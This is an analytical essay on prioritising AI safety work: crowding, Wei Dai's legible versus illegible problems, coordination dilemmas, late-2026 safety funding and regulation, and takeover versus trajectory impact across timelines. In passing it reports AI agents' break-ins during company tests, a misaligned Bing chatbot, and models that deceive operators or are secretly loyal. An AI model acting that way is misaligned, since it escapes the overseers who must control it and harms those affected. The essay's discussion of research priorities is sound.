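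Companies spend little on large-scale risks, but this is only weak evidence that work to reduce these risks is ineffective. Competition and the ability to impose risks on other people can keep spending low regardless of how much good the work would do.

Buck Shlegeris, who proposed the logistic curve for the chance of success, admitted in a forum post to misjudging what others would do. Shlegeris had come to think that people would obviously try simple versions of several alignment researchers' ideas by default. These included debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, and using existing AI systems to help people evaluate new ones. Developers who already ask AI systems for answers will naturally ask them for help with evaluation too. But Shlegeris was unsure whether developers would take these ideas as far as they could go, so the discount for crowding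 applies more to the simple versions than to the difficult ones.

The share of the work that companies do also depends on how gradually AI advances. If dangerous systems follow years of weaker ones with similar faults, many people will have worked on those faults for commercial reasons, and someone worried about takeover should look for what those people are likely to miss. If dangerous systems arrive suddenly, few others will have had a reason to work on the problem.

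### Wei Dai's argument against solving well-understood problems

Crowding normally means that extra work does a little good. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, argues that some popular safety work may do harm. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) reasons roughly as follows:

1. Company leaders and policymakers understand some safety problems, which Dai calls legible. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while these problems appear unsolved.
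2. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so it brings deployment forward.
3. Other problems are illegible, because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well deploy a system while these remain unsolved.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. Work on legible problems therefore has low or even negative value, and work on illegible ones has much higher value if other things, such as tractability, are equal.

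Dai adds that illegible problems are probably neglected too, since researchers and funders are likely to miss them for the same reasons leaders do. Making such a problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. It may even be a better use of time than working on a solution, since developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. Once leaders understand the problem, further work on solving it can become harmful if other problems are still hidden.

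Dai's example of a legible problem is AI systems that help people build biological weapons on request. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because most readers won't see them as problems. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, which introduces an interview with Dai, describes them as crucial issues that almost nobody is thinking about. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists many candidates, including that AI might corrupt people's values by giving them enormous power, or manipulate them without anyone intending it. AI systems might also be bad at philosophy, which would matter if people relied on them to settle moral questions. Dai finds it hard to believe that anyone could make all of these problems clear to the people who matter, and suggests it may be better to convince leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist.

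An invented example shows how much depends on whether leaders really wait. Suppose people must solve one legible and one illegible problem before deployment to avoid a catastrophe. Each year that the illegible problem is still open, they have a 10% chance of solving it. A large research programme could solve the legible problem in five years instead of six.

If leaders wait to deploy until the legible problem is solved, the programme cuts the time for solving the illegible problem from six years to five, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 47% to 41%. If leaders will deploy after six years regardless, and the programme raises the chance of solving the legible problem by then from 60% to 90%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 28% to 42%. With these figures, the programme does harm on average only if the probability that leaders would wait is above about 70%.

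### Replies to Dai

Many of the critics in the discussion of Dai's essay doubt that leaders would wait. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expects competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone showed them it had a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. Dai replies that the argument can be restated to cover only problems likely to delay deployment.

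That reply keeps the argument valid but makes it apply to fewer problems. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, but Anthropic published descriptions of two alignment problems that still contributed to its later break-ins. Understanding a problem sometimes leads a company to wait, so a researcher needs to judge whether it would for the problem in question.

Dai traces the argument to feeling uneasy on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One critic answers that without Carlsmith's work, Anthropic's specification of how its models should behave would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. Flaws in such a document probably wouldn't delay a release, so improving it wouldn't bring the release forward.

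Other replies accept that leaders wait but question the advice. Dai suggests that Paul Christiano, for example, might say that some obscure problems depend on clear ones. People may need experience training today's models with RLHF before they can align systems whose work is too hard for people to judge. Dai would then ask whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

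A critic similarly objects that problems become easier to solve as they become clearer, because researchers can reproduce them in experiments. Dai compares legible and illegible problems that are equally tractable, but few pairs of problems may meet that condition. The critic concedes that clear problems also attract more people, so the gain in tractability has to outweigh the crowding.

Legibility also comes in degrees, as Dai acknowledges, and trying to solve a half-understood problem can be a good way to explain it. For example, a test that catches a model deceiving its operators helps researchers fix the deception and gives executives a reason to take it seriously. People disagree about which problems leaders already understand. Dai may see most alignment research on current models as work on legible problems, but a researcher who thinks executives don't understand deception could do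 the same research and believe it follows Dai's advice.

John Wentworth thinks the usual ways of making progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, but isn't very concerned that this progress will make people overconfident and hasten deployment. The main example is RLHF, which Wentworth criticised in 2022 for hiding faults. This objection doesn't depend on how leaders respond, and researchers can test it by checking whether a training method makes hidden faults more common. It applies only to particular methods, so it gives no reason to avoid a legible problem if a harmless method is available.

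Wentworth is suspicious of any argument that people should avoid an improvement because others will react badly to it. Dai replies that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thinks that argument depends much less on other people's reactions, because capabilities research directly involves building something dangerous.

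### Safer systems that nobody should deploy yet

Two years before Dai, Guest and colleagues warned of a related danger, that safety work can create a false sense of security, especially if it makes current systems behave well but won't work on more capable ones. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which Microsoft could apparently have made less blatantly misaligned in 2023 using existing methods. They suggest that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the chatbot's behaviour made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm.

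They also describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose the developer gains 10 from deployment and society as a whole gains 20, but in a catastrophe the developer would lose 100 and society 1,000. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. The table shows what happens as safety improves.

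| Chance of catastrophe if deployed | Developer's choice | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Does not deploy | 0 |
| 5% | Deploys | −30 |
| 1% | Deploys | +10 |

Reducing the risk from 15% to 5% makes society worse off. Making the risk more legible wouldn't help, because the developer already understands it perfectly and accepts it. Guest and colleagues propose that governments license risky systems, which would let regulators block a deployment at 5%. They remain confident that alignment work is very beneficial overall if people take such precautions.

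The arguments from Dai and from Guest and colleagues are strongest as reasons to avoid work that would remove the last obstacle to a particular deployment. Anyone considering such work should ask what the company would do once the work succeeded. The arguments are much weaker as reasons to avoid well-understood problems in general.

### Counting the wrong effort

People can easily overestimate how crowded a problem is by counting work that has little to do with it. A reply to Shlegeris imagines a company that develops a self-driving car by adding a patch each time the car misbehaves. After 1,001 patches the car drives reasonably well, but nobody learns how to align a more general system from a patch that makes the car pay more attention to street signs. If every company worked like this, a vast industry could be making AI products reliable while hardly anyone worked on the faults that lead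 to takeover.

Another mistake is to treat promised effort as if it already existed. Suppose 100 researchers work on a problem, and a government has promised 1,900 more but has only an even chance of keeping its word. Someone who counts the promise in full divides by 2,000 to estimate one more researcher's leverage. If the chance of success is the same whether or not the government keeps its promise, averaging the leverage in the two cases gives an estimate about ten times as high. Dividing by the expected number of researchers, 1,050, also gives too low an estimate, because most of the average leverage comes from the case where the government breaks its promise.

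Late effort can't always replace early effort. Some experiments take years no matter how many people work on them, and researchers may need just as long to refine an argument and persuade sceptics. A field that will be crowded in five years may therefore have urgent work for one person today.

People may also assume that other teams' work is good, or that the teams will fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose ten teams each have a 20% chance of finding a reliable way to detect deception. If their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and an eleventh team with the same chance adds only 2 percentage points. But if all ten rely on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the overall chance is only 20%. An eleventh team with an independent method then adds 16 points, while one that copies the others adds nothing. So people can't tell from the number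 of teams alone whether a newcomer with a different approach is needed.

### When everyone waits for someone else

A problem can also be neglected because each group that could work on it expects another to. Game theorists call a simple version of this the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts gives something up, so each person would prefer that somebody else do it.

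Suppose several organisations could each build a test for deceptive AI. The test is worth 10 to every organisation, whoever builds it, and building it takes resources worth 5. An organisation that builds it is certain to gain a net 5. One that waits gains 10 if another organisation builds the test and nothing if none does. Building and waiting have the same expected gain when there is a 50% chance that nobody else builds the test.

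If n organisations choose independently and each waits with the same probability, this condition determines that probability at equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing its behaviour. Each then waits with probability 0.5^(1/(n − 1)).

| Organisations that could build the test | Chance that a given one builds it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
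| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 20 | 4% | 48% |

A single organisation would always build the test, since it is worth more than it costs. With twenty capable organisations, there is almost an even chance that nobody builds it, so an observer can't safely assume that one of them is handling the problem.

Charitable donors face the same difficulty when they know each other's preferences. *Philanthropic coordination*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors who share a favourite charity but disagree about the next best. Each may give to their own second choice, assuming that the other will fund the favourite. If both do this, the favourite gets nothing.

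The charity evaluator GiveWell describes a similar problem in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. In its example, two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will pay, they have an incentive to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell would prefer that they tell each other the truth and each pay half.

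GiveWell tried something similar in 2014. It thought that SCI, one of its recommended charities, should raise at most $6.3 million, but a donor who planned to give $1 million preferred a limit of $8.3 million. SCI would have raised about $6.3 million if GiveWell had subtracted the donor's gift from what it asked others to give, and about $7.3 million if the donor had kept the gift secret until the end of the year. They settled on $6.8 million, halfway between, so that the donor would not regret having told GiveWell. GiveWell and Good Ventures, a foundation that follows its advice, also announced the foundation's grants before most other donors gave, so that those donors would not try to wait for the foundation to give first.

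A large funder can also cause others to withdraw by giving too much. Arbital's *Why waiting to donate harms charities* quotes GiveWell explaining in 2015 that it did not want Good Ventures to fill the entire funding gap of every strong opportunity. If it did, other donors would learn to avoid those causes, and total support could end up much lower than it should be.

An AI company might not build a safety test because it expects a government institute to do it, while the institute expects a university to do it and the university assumes the company is building it in secret. If all three announced what they were working on and what they had decided not to do, each could see that nobody was building the test. Announcing that work has stopped may be especially useful, since outsiders tend to assume it continues.

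### When a crowded field needs one more person

Crowding reduces the value of adding one more person to do the same work, but it can increase the value of changing what the others do. Suppose a government pays for 2,000 researcher-years of AI safety work, of which 100 are relevant to deception. One more researcher on deception adds one researcher-year. An official who redirects 1% of the total to deception adds 20, but loses whatever good those 20 would have done in their previous work. If the whole programme had only 100 researcher-years, redirecting 1% would add one.

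Guest and colleagues suggest that such an official might be useful in large funding programmes with broad aims and vague definitions of safety. They worry that these programmes will pay for research that mainly makes AI more capable, because applicants can describe it as safety work. A precise definition in the call for proposals, or a reviewer who can tell the difference, could improve a great deal of spending with little effort. But an outsider with no realistic way to influence the budget should still treat the field as crowded.

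Skills that complement other people's work can also become more valuable as a field grows. A software tool that saves every researcher 1% of their time adds the equivalent of 20 researchers to a field of 2,000 but only one to a field of 100. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours' framework focuses on neglectedness at the expense of individuals' traits. It adds that the framework doesn't apply where progress does little good until somebody combines the work at the end.

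For example, a government might need reliable tests, a secure place to run them and trained inspectors before it can license powerful AI systems. If 2,000 researcher-years have gone into finishing the tests and the secure site but nobody has trained any inspectors, the first few inspectors will make all that work useful. Someone who could train inspectors but looked only at the 2,000 researcher-years would think the field was a poor choice.

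### Counting effort problem by problem

Correcting a discount for crowding means naming a specific problem and counting only the effort that helps solve it. The table shows this count for a donor who wants to fund tests for deception in the crowded future from the earlier comparison. That future had 2,000 researcher-years of effort, and the table's breakdown of them is invented.

| What the researchers do | Researcher-years | Relevance to tests for deception | Relevant researcher-years |
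|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that stop people misusing AI | 800 | 0% | 0 |
| Training models to follow instructions | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| Reading models' internal activity | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Posts promised but not yet filled | 144 | 0% for now | 0 |
| Tests for deception | 56 | 100% | 56 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 100 |

As in the earlier comparison, cutting the effort from 2,000 researcher-years to 100 raises the crowded future's priority from 3.0 to 60 if the chance of success stays at 60%. That puts it above the affectable future's 37.5 and raises its share of total priority from about 6% to 55%.

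The donor should check where that 60% came from. If it is a direct estimate based on what the 100 are achieving, the donor can keep it. But if it assumed that all 2,000 were working on deception, the true chance is lower. With b = 1, one twentieth of the effort gives one twentieth of the odds, so the chance of success falls to 7% and the priority to about 16. That is still more than five times the original figure, but it no longer exceeds the priority of the affectable future.

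The priority also depends on the relevance weights. If training models to follow instructions is 12% relevant instead of 2%, the total rises to 170 and the priority falls to 35, slightly below the affectable future's. The donor can improve these estimates by asking the people involved whether the tests for deception would suffer if they stopped working. Their answers are better evidence than a department's name or budget size.

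The same 2,000 researcher-years give a different result for a donor interested in filters against misuse. At least 800 of them are relevant to that problem, so with the same chance of success its priority would be at most 7.5. So one donor can be right to discount this future for crowding while another is right to make it their top priority. To count this way for a real future, both would need to know how much governments and companies are spending on each risk.

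## What governments and companies are doing, and about which risks

In late 2026, governments and companies are putting the most identifiable effort into the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also put substantial effort into misalignment, but it is poorly documented. Much less effort is visible on the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, or the risk that people slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work and decisions their influence depends on.

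### Money and staff

Britain's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year (about $88 million), employs more than 100 technical staff, and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT (2026). In October the government promised it another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), nearly two years of its current budget.

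The American counterpart is much smaller. The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year. NIST (2026), the agency that houses it, gives $11 million, and the think tank IFP gives $15 million. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials now report informally to the White House. Critics fear that this arrangement will let politicians alter or mute its findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more prominence and money.

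NIST plans to raise the centre's budget to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. But it describes the purpose as speeding up AI innovation, spreading American AI abroad and keeping the country ahead of its competitors. Even if Congress approves the whole increase, only part of it might fund safety work.

Charitable funders spend far more than either government body. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen of them, whose grants add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total overstates AI safety funding. More than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans to spend on catastrophic risks of every kind, and the total counts some money twice because one funder gives to another.

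Funding can also turn out higher or lower than expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the programmer Jaan Tallinn, estimated that its main 2026 round would distribute $14–28 million, then recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money apparently never arrived. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the expected total, but by 1 November it had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

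About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 did other work such as policy. These figures are rough estimates, and they don't show how many people were working on any one risk.

There is no comparable figure for what the large companies spend on safety. Their spending on buildings and equipment is public. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, though not all of this is for AI.

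| Yearly spending | Amount | For every $1,000 of capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | $10–15 million | 1–2 cents |
| UK AI Security Institute, before October's increase | about $88 million | 12 cents |
| Thirteen charitable funders, expected in 2026 | up to $1.85 billion | $2.50 |
| Safety teams at the large companies | No comparable figure | No figure |
| Capital spending by the four companies, planned for 2026 | about $740 billion | $1,000 |

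Leverage depends on how much effort a problem already receives, so the last column does not prove that safety is neglected. If Amazon cancelled half its data centres, safety would receive the same effort as before. Capital spending still matters, because it brings more capable systems sooner, leaving less time for safety work, and because it shows how much the companies could afford to spend on safety. In the *AI 2040* scenario, even the companies that race under Plan D put at least 1% of their resources into safety. One per cent of the four companies' capital spending would be $7.4 billion, four times what all the charitable funders expect to give. The companies' own safety spending, which is missing from the table, could therefore be larger than the table's three rows combined.

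### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the models' advanced capabilities. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025. The code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include a seizure of power by people who control AI.

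The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million.

The first test of these powers may come soon. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the duty to prevent loss of control would do little about experiments inside a company, where the most capable models are kept for their first months.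 A win for the Commission would give every developer a strong financial reason to contain its test systems, whether or not customers care.

The US federal government has acted without such a law, through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) divides the order into three parts: better cyber defences for government systems, a voluntary framework under which developers consult the government before releasing advanced models, and action against criminals who use AI. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences anyway unless a statute authorised it.

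Ten days later the Commerce Department used another power, export controls, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from the public until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July the government cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a company that has watched this happen to a competitor can't treat later requests as voluntary. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but it grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

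Two episodes show that the government can delay a model's release, but not what the model has to do to pass. The government finished its framework in August, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. CBS News reported in September that officials still had not made it public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Adam Conner, who made the case for the think tank, asked in the legal publication Lawfare which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

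Someone judging how crowded these problems are can count this as real effort against hacking, but not against misalignment, because outsiders can't check whether officials look for misalignment.

### What companies have promised

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The accord's four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, and are morally but not legally binding (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

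The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The auditors' findings have no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any of its models.

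The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is vaguer still. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and say they will alert each other to serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

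A company's promise to spend money is easier to check than its promise to be careful. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, has announced no new recipients in 2026 and seems to be winding down. The companies kept that promise, but the sum was tiny for them. Nvidia has since committed computing power that it values at $250 million, spread over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Until researchers receive it, this is still an unfulfilled commitment, like the unfilled government posts in the earlier example.

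### Assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders have more access than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to what these six write, but it no longer has the veto it had over METR's earlier review. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

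OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed range of questions. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner reports to a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish its view. Publication has some force, since METR's finding that Anthropic's risk report could not confidently rule out misalignment is now on record. But if a company releases a new model every few months, a delayed warning may arrive after the model it concerns has reached the public. Readers also can't judge how strong a conclusion is if the examples behind it are redacted.

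These arrangements let a small number of people see a lot and are among the few company efforts that clearly bear on misalignment.

### The same effort, sorted by problem

Britain's October budget package is one of the few with public spending figures for particular risks. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives a total of about £600 million and reports that biosecurity gets the largest share, including £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. Together with £120 million for the AI Security Institute, these items total £415 million for security, with about 40% going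 to biological threats and 31% to cyber threats.

The remaining 29% goes to the institute, which gives seven examples of its research areas. Three concern misalignment: whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control them if they don't, and whether they could evade control. Two concern misuse, one concerns AI's influence on people's views and autonomy, and one concerns society's resilience. If the new £120 million were divided equally among the seven, misalignment would get about £51 million, or 12% of the security money, and AI's influence on people would get about £17 million, though the real division could be quite different.

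Charitable money is harder to sort by risk. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, a category that covers several risks. The OpenAI Foundation's work on what it calls AI resilience covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people. Of the thirteen funders, only Germany's GTR AI Safety Fund lists both concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on people as topics. It has €50 million to spend on six topics over three to seven years, so an equal split would give each topic between €1 million and €3 million a year.

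| Problem | Government funding with a public figure | Other funding | Rules and official tests | Are others acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | £130 million in the UK package | No separate figure | EU duty; US tests before release | True |
| Biological misuse | £165 million in the UK package | Up to £200 million in model credits | EU duty; US tests unknown | True |
| Misalignment | No separate figure; perhaps £51 million of the UK package | Part of Coefficient Giving's $351 million | EU duty on loss of control; US tests unknown | Partly true |
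| Seizure of power with AI | No figure | No separate figure; perhaps €1–3 million a year from GTR | No specific duty in the EU code | False |
| Slower loss of human influence | No separate figure; perhaps £17 million of the UK package | No separate figure; perhaps €1–3 million a year from GTR | EU duty on manipulation covers a small part | Partly true, but the effort is small |

Governments test models for cyber misuse, pay for defences against it and have already held back models because of it. Companies and their customers also lose money when hackers succeed, so much of this work would continue even if nobody were worried about catastrophe. A general discount for crowding is therefore reasonable here. It would become doubtful if the US framework turned out to let models through regardless of test results, or if AI were finding flaws faster than people could fix them.

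**Biological misuse.** OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models to the British government's money, although the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, lists ten projects it would like somebody to start, all in biosecurity. Most of the British money with a known purpose pays for detecting threats and developing countermeasures. Stopping models from helping with a weapon is a separate effort, and it may be less crowded than the total funding suggests.

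**Misalignment.** A careless count is most misleading here, because the sums are large but their relevance is uncertain. Some of the work is clearly relevant. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of more than £27 million from backers that include charities and AI companies. Coefficient Giving has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep misaligned systems under control. Two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, are jointly offering university teams awards of about $1.5 million for research that includes interpretability and control. Misalignment is therefore getting some attention, but adding up the £415 million, the $1.85 billion and the six companies' promises would not show that the problem is taken care of.

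This verdict could change in either direction if the leading developers published how many people work on faults that customers can't see. "Others are acting" would be true if the number was several thousand, but if it was a few dozen, most of the apparent effort would be product quality work and the discount would have little basis. It would also help to have the first audits under the accord, provided that auditors examine misalignment and publish what they find, and a decision on whether the EU's research exemption covers internal testing.

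**Seizure of power with AI.** No government budget or binding duty described here specifically targets this risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $31 million in a track called Freedom and $8 million in one called Fairness. Some of those grants may help, but we can't tell how many from the track names alone. There is also a lot of indirect effort, since courts, elections and competition law all exist partly to stop anyone from gaining too much power. That is a reason to expect some protection by default, but these institutions may not be ready for a group that controls the most capable AI.

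Action on other risks can also worsen the concentration of power. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration that secretly decides who gets early access to new models could favour its own party before an election, or a company in which the president's family has invested. A donor should count secret control over releases as effort against hacking, but possibly as a setback to effort against the concentration of power. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts. If Congress passed such rules, or if a large funder published substantial grants on the subject, the verdict would change to partly true.

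**Slower loss of human influence.** The AI Security Institute works on how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy, and the OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects. Ministries of labour and education deal with parts of the problem without calling it AI safety. No one seems to be responsible for the whole problem, including the possibility that each change looks acceptable on its own while people end up with little say over their future. If the institute published a budget for its work on human influence, it would show whether the team has two people or thirty, which is a large enough difference to change what one more researcher should do.

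## Near and distant AI timelines as a test case

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research. They are a good test case because the number of years remaining affects all three reasons. If AI is distant, governments, companies and donors have more time to act, which makes that future more crowded. Their work should also make a takeover less likely, so people discount distant AI for default success as well. If AI is very near, slow projects won't finish in time, and people sometimes discount that future as hopeless.

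AI timelines are too uncertain for anyone to avoid the problem by picking a date. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a wide range. His own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, has a wide range. He gives a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive during the current US presidential term, and a 24% chance that it will arrive after January 2037.

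### An early calculation

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that arrives within twenty years with work for AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. The comparison multiplies three ratios:

value of near-AI work ÷ value of later-AI work = (probability of near AI ÷ probability of later AI) × (usefulness of today's work for near AI ÷ its usefulness for later AI) × (total effort before later AI ÷ total effort before near AI)

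Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated that near AI was much less likely than later AI (a median ratio of 0.22), that today's work was somewhat better suited to near AI (1.5), and that the total effort before later AI would be ten times as large. Multiplying these medians gives 3.3, so by these estimates another unit of work would do about three times as much good if it were aimed at near AI.

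Crowding accounts for almost all of this result, and its ratio was also the hardest to estimate. The five answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, near-AI work is worth about half as much as later-AI work if the ratio is 1.4, and ten times as much if it is 30. The probabilities are also out of date, since Ryan Greenblatt now gives a roughly 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research by March 2031.

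Cotton-Barratt also considered work that makes a field grow. Suppose someone recruits enough people to make the field 1% larger, and it stays 1% larger than it would have been as it grows. If each doubling of effort does equal good, the extra 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, however large the field is by then. On the median estimates, this kind of work was about one and a half times as valuable for later AI as for earlier AI. Crowding is therefore a strong reason against doing research today that thousands of people could do in 2040, but a weak one against recruiting and training those people.

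### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question the common view that short AI timelines offer the most leverage. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies probably builds it first, in a world much like the present one. Governments make little use of AI, and no binding treaty exists. Capabilities then rise very quickly, mainly through better software. People who fund AI safety have a lot of money but can't spend most of it in time.

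By 2035, China may be ahead if it has learned to make its own advanced chips, and new companies may have overtaken the current leaders. Governments and the public will have had almost a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower too, which could give people a long time to use AI systems of roughly human ability for safety work.

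The note appeared in January 2026, so its earliest date is now only a year away.

### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways to improve the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a group from using AI to stage a coup. If s is the chance of avoiding takeover and v is the value of the future when people do avoid it, then:

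takeover impact = increase in s × v

trajectory impact = s × increase in v

Suppose distant AI has a 90% chance of avoiding takeover and near AI has a 50% chance. A complete solution to takeover would add 50 percentage points to s if AI is near, but only 10 if it is distant. A small contribution also adds less in the distant case, because the logistic curve is flatter at 90% than at 50%. But a reform that raises v by 0.01 adds 0.005 to expected value in the near case and 0.009 in the distant case, because people are more likely to survive to benefit from it in the distant case.

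When AI takeover is less likely, preventing it is less valuable, but improving what comes afterwards is more valuable. A discount for default success that is right for an alignment researcher would therefore be a mistake for someone who works on preventing coups.

Many projects do both. An independent audit of an AI company might expose a misaligned model and make it harder for executives to train a model that is secretly loyal to them. Anyone assessing such a project should add the two impacts, which could easily be largest under different timelines.

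### What avoiding a takeover is worth

Preventing a takeover does more good if the future that follows is better. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated v for the three dates by asking how likely people are to reach a future close to the best possible one. They multiplied four probabilities, each estimated given that no takeover happens and that people have avoided the failures in the rows above it.

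| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
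| Value of the future without takeover (v) | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Both rate 2035 highest. A fast transition in 2027 makes it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045, China or another authoritarian state is more likely to control much of the future, and they expect that to concentrate power too.

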